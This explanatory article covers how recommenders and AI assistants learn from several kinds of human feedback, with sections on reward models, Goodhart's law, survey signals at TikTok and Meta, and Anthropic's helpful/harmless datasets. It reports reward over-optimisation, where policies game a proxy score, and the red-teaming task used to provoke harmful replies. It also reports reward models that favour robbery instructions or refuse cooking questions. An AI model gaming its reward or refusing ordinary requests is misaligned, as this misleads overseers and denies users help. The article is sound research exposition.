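# Training recommenders and AI assistants on several kinds of human feedback at once

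## Recommenders, human feedback and the trouble with a single measure

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person, usually without a query, such as posts in a social media feed, the next video or songs in a playlist. An AI assistant is a language model that composes answers to what a person types. Engineers use a numerical score to represent how good an item or answer is, then adjust the system to select or produce whatever scores highest. The score has often been based on one kind of evidence, such as clicks for a recommender or, for an assistant, a single judgment of which answer is better. Developers can instead ask people to judge several qualities separately, such as an answer's usefulness, accuracy and potential for harm, and train on all of those judgments at once.

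### How a recommender chooses

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic design that most large commercial recommenders share. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough search then picks a few hundred to a few thousand candidates from a pool that can contain billions of items. A slower model scores each candidate, largely by predicting how the user will respond to it, and the highest-scoring items make up the feed. Many systems add a final pass that compares the remaining items with one another, so that posts on one subject do not crowd out everything else.

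The social network X offers a concrete case. In the documentation that X (2026) published with its ranking code in May, a neural network estimates the probability that the viewer will take each of fifteen actions on a post, among them liking it, replying, lingering over it, blocking its author and reporting it. The score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. To use invented weights, suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. A second post with a 20% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a reply and no chance of a report scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. The first post ranks higher, even though the viewer is half as likely to like it.

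Twitter, now X, used a formula of this kind. In April 2023 its ranking drew on ten types of engagement, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter was the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula.

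### Why engagement became the measure

Clicks, shares and watch time are engagement signals, which are traces of behaviour that engineers treat as evidence of value. The first recommenders used ratings instead. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* traces the history back to GroupLens, a 1990s system that asked readers of the Usenet discussion forum to rate posts with a single keystroke, and to Netflix, which used star ratings. Few people would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to behaviour, which takes no extra effort from the user to record. Stray and colleagues say there is many orders of magnitude more behavioural data than survey answers or paid annotation.

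Ranking by predicted engagement also keeps people on the platform. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collected the public evidence after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological test group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These figures slightly overstate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement, because the ordinary feeds also used many other factors, and nobody knows how much of the gap each one explains.

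What keeps people on a platform can still be a poor guide to what they value. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the article was worth reading, but a headline can draw clicks to an article that isn't, which is how Partnership on AI explains clickbait. In 2012, YouTube replaced clicks with a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks dropped at first, but retention rose in the long run. Many of the workshop participants reported that items with higher predicted engagement tended to score worse on their own quality measures, though Cunningham and colleagues caution that a platform cannot infer this relationship directly from its logs, because the logs cover only items that the ranking had already favoured. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that behaviour also diverged from stated judgment among 715 users of X.

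### The same structure in an AI assistant

An assistant writes its own candidate answers instead of choosing from a stock of finished items as a recommender does. Otherwise the two correspond closely. Both have a model that scores the candidates and a procedure that favours high scores. The system being trained, which produces the answers or the ranking, is called the policy.

The score comes from people's preferences. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one, because judging an answer is far easier than writing a good one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert distinguishes ratings, which grade one answer in isolation, from rankings, which compare answers. For Anthropic's early Claude models, annotators used an eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no option for a tie. In practice, almost every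 developer reduces such judgments to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training, which discards how strong the preference was.

A reward model learns from these pairs to predict how people would score an answer that nobody has judged yet. Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

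$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should prefer A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the first example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty over all pairs.

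The case for using this formula is less settled than its popularity suggests. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that it came from matching players in games and that its use for scoring answers lacks a clear justification. Lambert objects more broadly that giving each answer a single score assumes stable, consistent preferences, whereas real preferences shift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed, and mix helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone and length.

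When an annotator's preference combines several qualities, it can be impossible to represent with a single score. Suppose an annotator compares answers on accuracy, kindness and brevity, and prefers whichever wins on two of the three. Answer A ranks first on accuracy, second on kindness and third on brevity. Answer B ranks third, first and second, and answer C ranks second, third and first. The annotator then prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No assignment of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal, so the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning each comparison, even though the annotator chooses without hesitation. Separate scores for accuracy, kindness and brevity would preserve the information that the single score loses.

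Developers can use the reward model in two ways. With best-of-K, the policy generates K answers to a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy. With reinforcement learning, developers change the policy step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely. Recommenders mostly resemble best-of-K, since they pick from candidates that others have made.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

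Designers usually cannot directly measure what they want more of (the target), such as satisfied readers or trustworthy answers, so the system optimises a measurable stand-in (the proxy). In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The looser modern version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

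Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Let the proxy equal the target plus a random error. Anyone who selects for a high proxy selects partly for a high target and partly for a lucky error, so the top of the list is less good than it looks. The post with the highest predicted click rate, for instance, is usually a good post whose appeal the model has also overestimated. If target and error are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, the expected target at a proxy score of $m$ is

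$$\mathbb{E}[\text{target} \mid \text{proxy} = m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{target}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If an item's true value and the error in its score have equal variances, an item that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly benign, because items with higher scores are still worth more on average.

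The benign result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of target and error with other distributions. If extreme errors are common enough (formally, if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the target), a higher score goes with a lower target value among the items with the very highest scores.

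*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone has observed how the proxy relates to the target. Watch time may track enjoyment well among ordinary videos, but a recommender that pushes it far enough ends up recommending eight-hour streams that people leave running while they sleep. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

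In *causal* Goodhart, the designer changes something that is correlated with the target but doesn't cause it. Good posts often have long comment threads because an interesting subject leads to both. Enlarging the comment box makes the threads longer without making the posts better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Publishers who learn that comments raise a post's ranking will write posts that bait people into commenting. Cunningham and colleagues recount that Facebook found something similar in 2019. Administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American identity-based groups and pages, and their main tactic was to copy material that had already drawn high engagement.

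### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Training or searching against a proxy can improve the target at first and then lead to over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy still rises while the target falls. Finding that stage with human judges is expensive because it takes a great many fresh judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised a policy against each smaller model. When they scored the results with the gold model, the score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

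Under the formula above, well-behaved noise cannot produce that decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to the extremal variant, in which the policy drifts towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may give an absurdly long one a high score, and the researchers had seen optimised policies produce such answers in other experiments. Their set-up leaves out another problem, the gap between what annotators choose and what people actually want, because the gold model stood in for both.

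Over-optimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. Lambert distinguishes the two in *Over Optimization*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, under the same measure. An over-optimised policy improves on its measure even on new prompts, but the measure itself is flawed. Gao and colleagues distinguish them less sharply, treating overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the score on a finite sample is the proxy and performance in general is the target.

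In the gold-model experiments, more comparisons made the reward model more reliable because the labels came from the gold model, which the researchers treated as the truth. If the labels had measured the wrong quality, such as clicks when the target was accuracy, more of them would only have made the reward model better at predicting clicks.

### Measuring how hard a system pushes

Statements about over-optimisation need some scale for the amount of pressure on a score. For best-of-K, the number K is a simple one: the best of a thousand answers has been through a harsher selection than the better of two. A more general scale is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$:

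$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is than it was under the old policy. It is measured in nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero, and a policy has a divergence of about 2.3 if every answer it gives is ten times as likely as before.

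For best-of-K, the divergence depends only on K and equals $\ln K - (K-1)/K$. This is 0.19 nats for two candidates, 1.4 for ten, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried. Pressure therefore grows slowly with K. A feed that shows the top post out of a thousand candidates selects about as hard as best-of-1,000, to the extent that the candidates resemble random draws.

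KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased it far more than best-of-K did for the same improvement. A policy can also change in ways that increase divergence without affecting the proxy or the target, while a small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour a great deal.

Developers often subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance from that point. In Gao and colleagues' runs, however, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not change the gold score at a given distance. They add that this result may depend on the training settings.

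### Two meanings of "ensemble"

If one score is unreliable, an obvious response is to use several. Engineers call such a set an ensemble, a term they use for two different designs.

Each model in an ensemble is trained to measure the same quality. A developer might train five reward models on the same comparisons for helpfulness, each from a different random starting point, and average their scores. If all five give an answer different scores, at least four of the scores must be wrong. Averaging can cancel errors that the models do not share, and Lambert lists reward model ensembles among the remedies for over-optimisation.

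Each signal in an ensemble of criteria measures a different quality, such as usefulness, accuracy or harmlessness, so the signals can diverge even when all of them are correct. Clear instructions for picking a neighbour's lock are useful to the person who asked, accurate, and harmful. Three flawless signals would give them high scores for usefulness and accuracy and a low score for harmlessness. An average of the three reflects a decision about how much usefulness should make up for how much harm, rather than a better estimate of a single true quantity.

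A formula with many terms may still measure few qualities. X adds up fifteen predictions, all about what the viewer might do on the platform. A post that makes people angry can raise the predicted replies, quotes and shares together, so several terms share the same error. Manheim and Garrabrant work out their four variants for a single measure and say in a footnote, without argument, that multiple measures follow similar dynamics. A combined score is still a proxy, and a hard enough search can find items that it overrates. But using several criteria could make such items rarer, provided that whatever inflates one signal doesn't inflate the others.

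## Asking people to judge recommendations on several criteria

To get a separate signal for each quality, designers have to ask people to judge each one. They can ask about only a tiny share of what a recommender shows, so they also need a way to predict the answers for the rest. Jonathan Stray describes both steps in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (2023), an article about recommenders for intelligence analysts, who have far more reports available than they can read.

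### How clicks and ratings can bias a recommender

The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, which helped to fund Stray's article, had challenged researchers to automate daily intelligence summaries tailored to each reader, in the style of the US President's Daily Brief. Such a system has to select reports before it can summarise them, so its first component is a recommender.

Suppose this recommender learns from what analysts click. People click more often on items near the top of a list, even when items further down are just as relevant. The software counts those clicks as evidence of relevance and ranks the same reports higher for other analysts, who then click on them too. A report that started at the top by chance can become the most widely read. Engineers can correct well for this position bias because they can estimate how often people would have clicked on the report at a different place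 in the list.

A loop that changes what people believe is harder to correct. An analyst who keeps seeing reports that favour one hypothesis may start to find it more plausible, click on more such reports, and so receive more of them. Asking the analyst to rate the reports may not help, because what the analyst has read also influences the ratings. Stray includes both user ratings and clicks among the signals that can drive such a loop. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* describes the same cycle for ordinary consumers, in which a system predicts what people will like, they rate the item after consuming it, and the ratings influence the next predictions.

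Intelligence agencies have a further problem, because analysts' conclusions affect what their agencies collect. Stray cites Paul Pillar's account of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion, which compares analysts to people facing a field of rocks who can turn over only a few. If policymakers keep asking about the same rocks, analysts write more reports on them, and whatever is under them looks like a bigger part of the problem than it is. Pillar blamed political pressure. Stray argues that a biased recommender could have the same effect, in which case analysts might never collect the evidence against a favoured hypothesis.

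This argument rests more on a plausible mechanism than on measurements. Many simulations show recommenders narrowing what people consume, but the simulations typically assume that people's preferences shift towards whatever they have just seen. Evidence from real platforms is more limited. Stray notes that experiments in which people were paid to stay off social media found more polarisation in some settings and less in others.

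### A rating scale as a second source of evidence

Stray's remedy is to give the recommender evidence of quality that doesn't come from engagement. Intelligence agencies already have a structured method, the IC (intelligence community) Rating Scale, for judging whether a report meets official analytic standards. A separate review of the field found that rigorous analysis is logical, objective, thorough, stringent and acute. Under Stray's proposal, people would use an instrument of this kind to rate a sample of the recommender's output, scoring each item separately on each quality.

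Designers could use these numbers to monitor average performance. Before releasing a new version, they would run an A/B test, randomly assigning users to the new or old version and comparing the ratings. After the release, they would keep collecting ratings to catch any decline. But this is slow, and a good average can hide poor results for one analyst.

They could also train a model to predict the ratings and use its predictions to rank reports. An analyst would then benefit from expensive human judgments even if nobody had rated a report chosen for that analyst. Stray thinks this could be much more powerful than checking averages.

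He argues for the rating scale because it supplies evidence other than clicks, which a scale with a single question would also do. He doubts that anyone can define a metric that nobody can game. He does not argue that combining several ratings would act as an ensemble or weaken Goodhart's law, so the claim about ensembles needs separate support.

The article proposes a design but reports no trial of it. Stray leaves open whether ordinary users or a dedicated team should do the rating, and whether they should judge single reports or a whole day's selection. He also warns that human ratings could make a system as unbiased as a careful analyst, but no more so.

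### Choosing the questions

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe two surveys that TikTok places in its video feed. One asks whether the viewer liked a recent video and offers three answers. The other asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok. Viewers who answer "no", or who say it is suitable only for adults, see a second screen that asks for their reasons, such as sexual content, violence, hatefulness or spam. Each reason can serve as a separate criterion. A person might dislike one video because it is dull and another because it is hateful, and a single question about liking would give both the same score.

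Some qualities are hard for viewers to judge. They know whether a video about a new diet held their interest, but may not know whether its medical claims are true. For some judgments, companies pay raters instead. Cunningham and colleagues cite Google, whose raters label search results according to written guidelines, and Facebook, whose professional raters have scored posts on how well they inform, connect and entertain.

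Small changes in wording can change people's answers. Several participants in a workshop organised by Cunningham and colleagues had found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get respondents to give any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, on a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

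A company can also choose a question because of the answers people give to it. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If designers pick a question because its answers agree with an existing measure, that agreement is weak evidence that the measure is right, and the question may add less new information than one they picked because they wanted to know the answer.

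*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tested three questions about videos. One asked how closely the video matched the viewer's interests, another asked whether it was worth their time, and a new one asked how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Before launching the new question, the researchers interviewed eight people for about half an hour each, asking what the question meant, which video they had in mind and how they had settled on an answer. Seven of the eight reliably distinguished the new question from the other two.

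The three surveys then ran separately in 18 countries, and each received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time well spent and 0.58 with answers about interests. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variation, about 40% and 34%. Wanting to return was more closely related to time well spent for videos about learning or do-it-yourself projects, and to interests for videos about celebrities and fashion.

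These figures suggest that the questions measure related but distinct qualities, as an ensemble of criteria requires. They are less informative about shared error, because the researchers averaged each person's answers within a type of content before comparing them, so the correlations do not describe answers about the same video. A person who rates everything generously would also have high averages on all three questions, and that habit cannot be distinguished from real agreement using these correlations.

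### Choosing whom to ask, and when

People decide for themselves whether to press a like or report button, and on many platforms a small minority of users produces most of the activity. A survey lets designers choose at random whom to ask and about which item. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their questions after randomly chosen videos, regardless of the video's position in the feed or whether the person had watched or skipped it. Surveying people only after completed videos would have missed everyone who gave up halfway. The researchers asked immediately and showed a playable thumbnail of the video so that people did not have to answer from memory.

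Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), some of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, point out two other advantages of questionnaires over likes. Questionnaires record dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction, and one person's answer does not affect another's. This independence removes one source of the popularity loop that Stray describes, in which early clicks attract later ones.

Like behavioural logs, random sampling still covers only videos that the recommender has shown, so predictions for other videos are extrapolations.

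### Correcting for people who don't answer

Most people ignore surveys, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. The usual correction is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each answer by one divided by the estimated probability that the person would respond, so answers from people who seldom respond count more.

In an invented example, a platform shows a survey about a video to 500 frequent viewers and 500 occasional viewers. Of the frequent viewers, 80% like the video and 20% answer the survey. Of the occasional viewers, 40% like the video and 5% answer. The true share of viewers who like the video is therefore 60%.

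| | Frequent viewers | Occasional viewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the survey | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Answers | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| "I like it" | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Weight of each answer | 5 | 20 | |
| Weighted answers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted "I like it" | 400 | 200 | 600 |

The raw answers give 90 out of 125, or 72%, because frequent viewers supply four-fifths of them. The weighted answers give 600 out of 1,000, which is correct. As a formula, with $y_i = 1$ if person $i$ liked the video and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ for that person's probability of answering, the estimate is

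$$\frac{\sum_i y_i / p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}$$

where both sums cover only the people who answered.

Weighting reduces bias but adds noise. Each occasional viewer who answers represents twenty people, so a few unusual answers can change the result a lot. By a standard approximation, the 125 weighted answers are about as precise as 80 answers of equal weight. To limit this noise, Bakhshi and colleagues trimmed the most extreme probabilities. They also checked that, after weighting, the people who answered resembled the full sample in age, region and activity.

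The method assumes that, among people with the same estimated probability of answering, those who answer resemble those who don't. If only 30% of the occasional viewers liked the video, but those who disliked it were more likely to swipe past the survey, the survey could still collect the same 10 likes and 15 dislikes from them. The weighted estimate would still be 60%, but the true figure would be 55%, and no one could detect the error from the answers.

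TikTok estimates the probabilities with a second neural network, which predicts whether a user will submit an answer. Yu and colleagues found that one of its most important inputs was how many surveys the user had submitted before. They measured the effect of weighting with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" higher than a randomly chosen "no", so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Weighting raised the AUC from 0.742 to 0.766 for the satisfaction survey and from 0.753 to 0.781 for complaints about sexual content.

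The gains were larger among the quarter of users least likely to answer, where the AUC for satisfaction rose from 0.71 to 0.855. But the corrected model still predicted only about half as many complaints about sexual content as this group made. The tests included only people who had eventually answered something, so they don't measure how well the model predicts the views of people who never answer.

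### Predicting answers that nobody has given

A ranking model needs a score for every candidate, but the user has answered survey questions about almost none of them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) frames the task as learning a ranking from behaviour while keeping it aligned with the few questionnaire answers available.

TikTok's solution is a network with one output for each possible answer. The network takes in what the company knows about the user, the video and its author, and passes it through three layers that all the outputs share. It then splits into branches, each with three small layers. One branch estimates the probability that the user would answer "I don't like it", and the others each estimate the probability of a complaint about a particular problem.

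Sharing the early layers helps because complaints about, say, violence are too rare to train a large network alone. Answers to the satisfaction survey can teach the shared layers which users and videos resemble one another, and the violence branch can build on that. A general form of the penalty that training tries to reduce is

$$L = \sum_c \sum_{i \in A_c} \frac{1}{p_{ic}} \, \ell(y_{ic}, \hat{y}_{ic})$$

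Here $A_c$ is the set of people who answered question $c$, and $p_{ic}$ is the estimated probability that person $i$ would answer it. The term $\ell$ is the same negative-logarithm penalty that developers use to train reward models, applied to the person's survey answer. Each answer updates only the shared layers and the branch for that question, so nobody has to answer every question.

The recommender then combines the survey model's predictions with the predicted likes and shares in a weighted sum. According to Yu and colleagues, launching the survey model reduced reports by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

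Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta used a simpler model, logistic regression, for the question about returning to the platform. It adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as a yes and the two negative answers as a no, and left out neutral answers because including them made the model less accurate. The inputs include the platform's existing predictions of what the user will do. The large ranking model behind those predictions has already learned a great deal from behaviour, so the simpler model needs fewer survey answers.

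Reusing those predictions can make the signals less independent. If the main model overestimates how long people will watch a certain kind of clickbait, and the survey model has learned that watched videos usually match people's interests, both will overrate the clickbait, even if people answered the survey honestly.

Testing the predictions is similarly difficult. Few TikTok users answer surveys about several videos, so the company could not directly measure how well its model ranked different videos for the same person. Yu and colleagues used reports, dislikes, likes and shares in place of the missing answers. This is a reasonable check on accuracy, but it gives a survey model a higher score for agreeing with engagement signals, so a model that correctly identified videos people liked and later regretted watching would score lower.

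Even good systems predict individual answers badly. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. In a simple linear model, videos with predicted scores one standard deviation above average would then get answers only 0.2 standard deviations above average, on average. Such small advantages can still add up over billions of recommendations. Several platforms also found that a model's performance differed between subjects, such as cats and politics, so designers may need to collect extra answers where predictions are weak.

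Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about individual items. The Knight-Georgetown Institute looked at a range of platforms and found the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive".

### Meta's survey model for Facebook Reels

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (January 2026) describes a survey-based model for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Each day, Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, converts them to yes or no, and trains a small model on them. The small model takes the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs, as in the design that Bakhshi and colleagues describe.

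The resulting User True Interest Survey model estimates the probability that a video will satisfy a given user. In the last stage of ranking, Meta gives videos with high estimates a modest boost and demotes those with low estimates. Meta also uses the model earlier, when selecting candidate videos, to help build a profile of each user's interests. This matters because the final stage can only rank videos already selected as candidates.

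Meta's earlier method used hand-written rules to infer from behaviour whether a video matched a user's interests. The survey model raised precision, the share of videos classed as matches that users agreed were matches, from 48.3% to 63.2%. It also raised accuracy, the share of all videos classified correctly, from 59.5% to 71.5%, and recall, the share of true matches found, from 45.4% to 66.1%. Social Media Today reported that the alignment of Meta's recommendations with users' true interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but that comparison appears to combine the earlier method's precision with the survey model's accuracy.

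Meta gives only percentages, but they are enough to work out approximate counts. Both sets of figures fit a test in which people said that about 39% of the videos matched their interests. For every 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as a match, and the user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Classed as a match, but the user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Classed as a mismatch, but the user called it a match | 215 | 133 |
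| Classed as a mismatch, and the user agreed | 416 | 456 |

The survey model improves on Meta's earlier rules in every row. But those rules were slightly less accurate than calling every video a mismatch, which would have been right about 61% of the time and found nothing to recommend. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to usefulness here. The percentages measure how well a method predicts survey answers, not how many of the videos in people's feeds matched their interests.

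Meta also tested the model in an A/B experiment with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. The better ratings show that the model's predictions work at scale, but Meta had trained it on the same survey question, so we would expect some improvement even if the question is a flawed measure of what people value. The small fall in violations is more independent evidence, because Meta did not train the model to reduce them. All of the results come from Meta's own account.

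### Whether survey signals bring people back

Companies are more likely to adopt a new signal if it increases retention, meaning that people keep returning. In 2024, several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. Other survey models did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and how the company defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

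Some has appeared since. Meta says that each use of its interest model in Reels improved retention, though it gives no figure. Bakhshi and colleagues give figures for all three of their questions. They first predicted who would return the next day from past behaviour, content and demographics, and then added one survey answer at a time:

| Information used | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
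| Behaviour, content and demographics | 78.0% | 0.830 |
| The same, plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 |
| The same, plus match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 |
| The same, plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 0.860 |

Only the question about returning produced a statistically significant gain. Among people with little recorded activity, it raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.70.

This finding and Meta's claim that a model of interest match improved retention on Reels can both be true. Knowing that someone found a video interesting may not help predict whether that person will come back tomorrow, but a feed that consistently shows more interesting videos may still bring more people back. The question about returning may predict so well partly because it captures people's habits. Someone who opens the app every morning can truthfully say "very likely" after almost any video. The researchers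 allowed for 28 days of past behaviour, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

They then ran a 14-day A/B test using predicted answers to the question about returning. Sessions per user increased by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the gain was barely distinguishable from zero. The effects on quality were larger. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

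Two weeks may be too short to judge retention. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, those users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group. Both cases involve quality scores instead of survey predictions, but they show that the wrong ranking can look better in a short test.

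Retention is also a different target from well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the change and those who had gone without it for six months. Changes in ranking affect survey answers about particular experiences, such as unwanted contact from strangers, more readily than answers about life as a whole.

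### Letting people say what they want

A survey can collect answers only to the questions its designers thought of. Buttons give people slightly more freedom. Meta found that Facebook users sometimes like a post and then press a button to see fewer posts like it, a preference that the like alone would not have shown.

Written requests could combine preferences that few surveys would ask about together, such as "more cooking videos, but nothing about losing weight". A language model could then score each candidate against the request, much as a survey model scores it against a predicted answer. Participants in a 2024 discussion by Cunningham and colleagues saw two obstacles. The language model would need enough information about each item to apply the request, and people would have to write whole sentences, though few use even much simpler controls.

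On most of the platforms at the workshop, only a few per cent of users used any ranking control other than the follow button. Better design can increase participation, and did so as much as tenfold on one platform. Defaults matter even more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

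Designers can also learn only so much from written requests because few people write them. If one user in a hundred writes a request, inverse-probability weighting would make each request represent a hundred people, most of whom may want something else. Requests therefore work better for adjusting the writer's own feed than for estimating what everyone values. As of January 2026, Meta listed large language models among the techniques it was still exploring to improve its survey-based recommendations.

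## Judging AI assistants for helpfulness, harmlessness and other qualities

TikTok and Meta can survey people who are already watching videos, but developers of AI assistants have mostly paid people to judge answers. This gives the developers more control over what each person reads and which instructions that person follows. They have collected judgments on separate criteria in three main ways: holding a different conversation for each criterion, ranking the same answers twice, and giving each answer several numerical ratings. Public datasets from 2022 to 2024 show each method in detail. The language models that wrote most of the answers are long out of date, but researchers were still building on this work in 2025.

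### A separate conversation for each criterion

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat in writing with language models at the AI company Anthropic. At each turn the worker picked one of two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for any help that a model could give in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. The other task was red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Its instructions, headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things", told workers to provoke the model into offensive or harmful replies and, at each turn, workers picked the more harmful one.

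Anthropic chose not to define helpfulness or harmfulness and let workers follow their own intuitions. But its helpfulness instructions told workers to check suspicious facts, never to reward a false statement, and to expect a polite refusal of highly inappropriate requests. If workers followed these instructions, their "helpfulness" labels also reflected their judgments of honesty, manners and some kinds of harm. In practice, workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

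The replies came from three successive sources:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial language model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several candidates, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

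At one stage, roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. Anthropic selected its regular workers by how well they wrote, not by how often they agreed with others. When the researchers later judged a sample of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Bai and colleagues then trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mixture from all helpfulness to all red-teaming in steps of 10%. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so these models were systematically scoring the wrong reply higher. For example, a model trained only on helpfulness data will tend to score instructions for a robbery above a refusal. A model trained only on red-teaming data will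 tend to score a refusal to answer a cooking question above a helpful reply.

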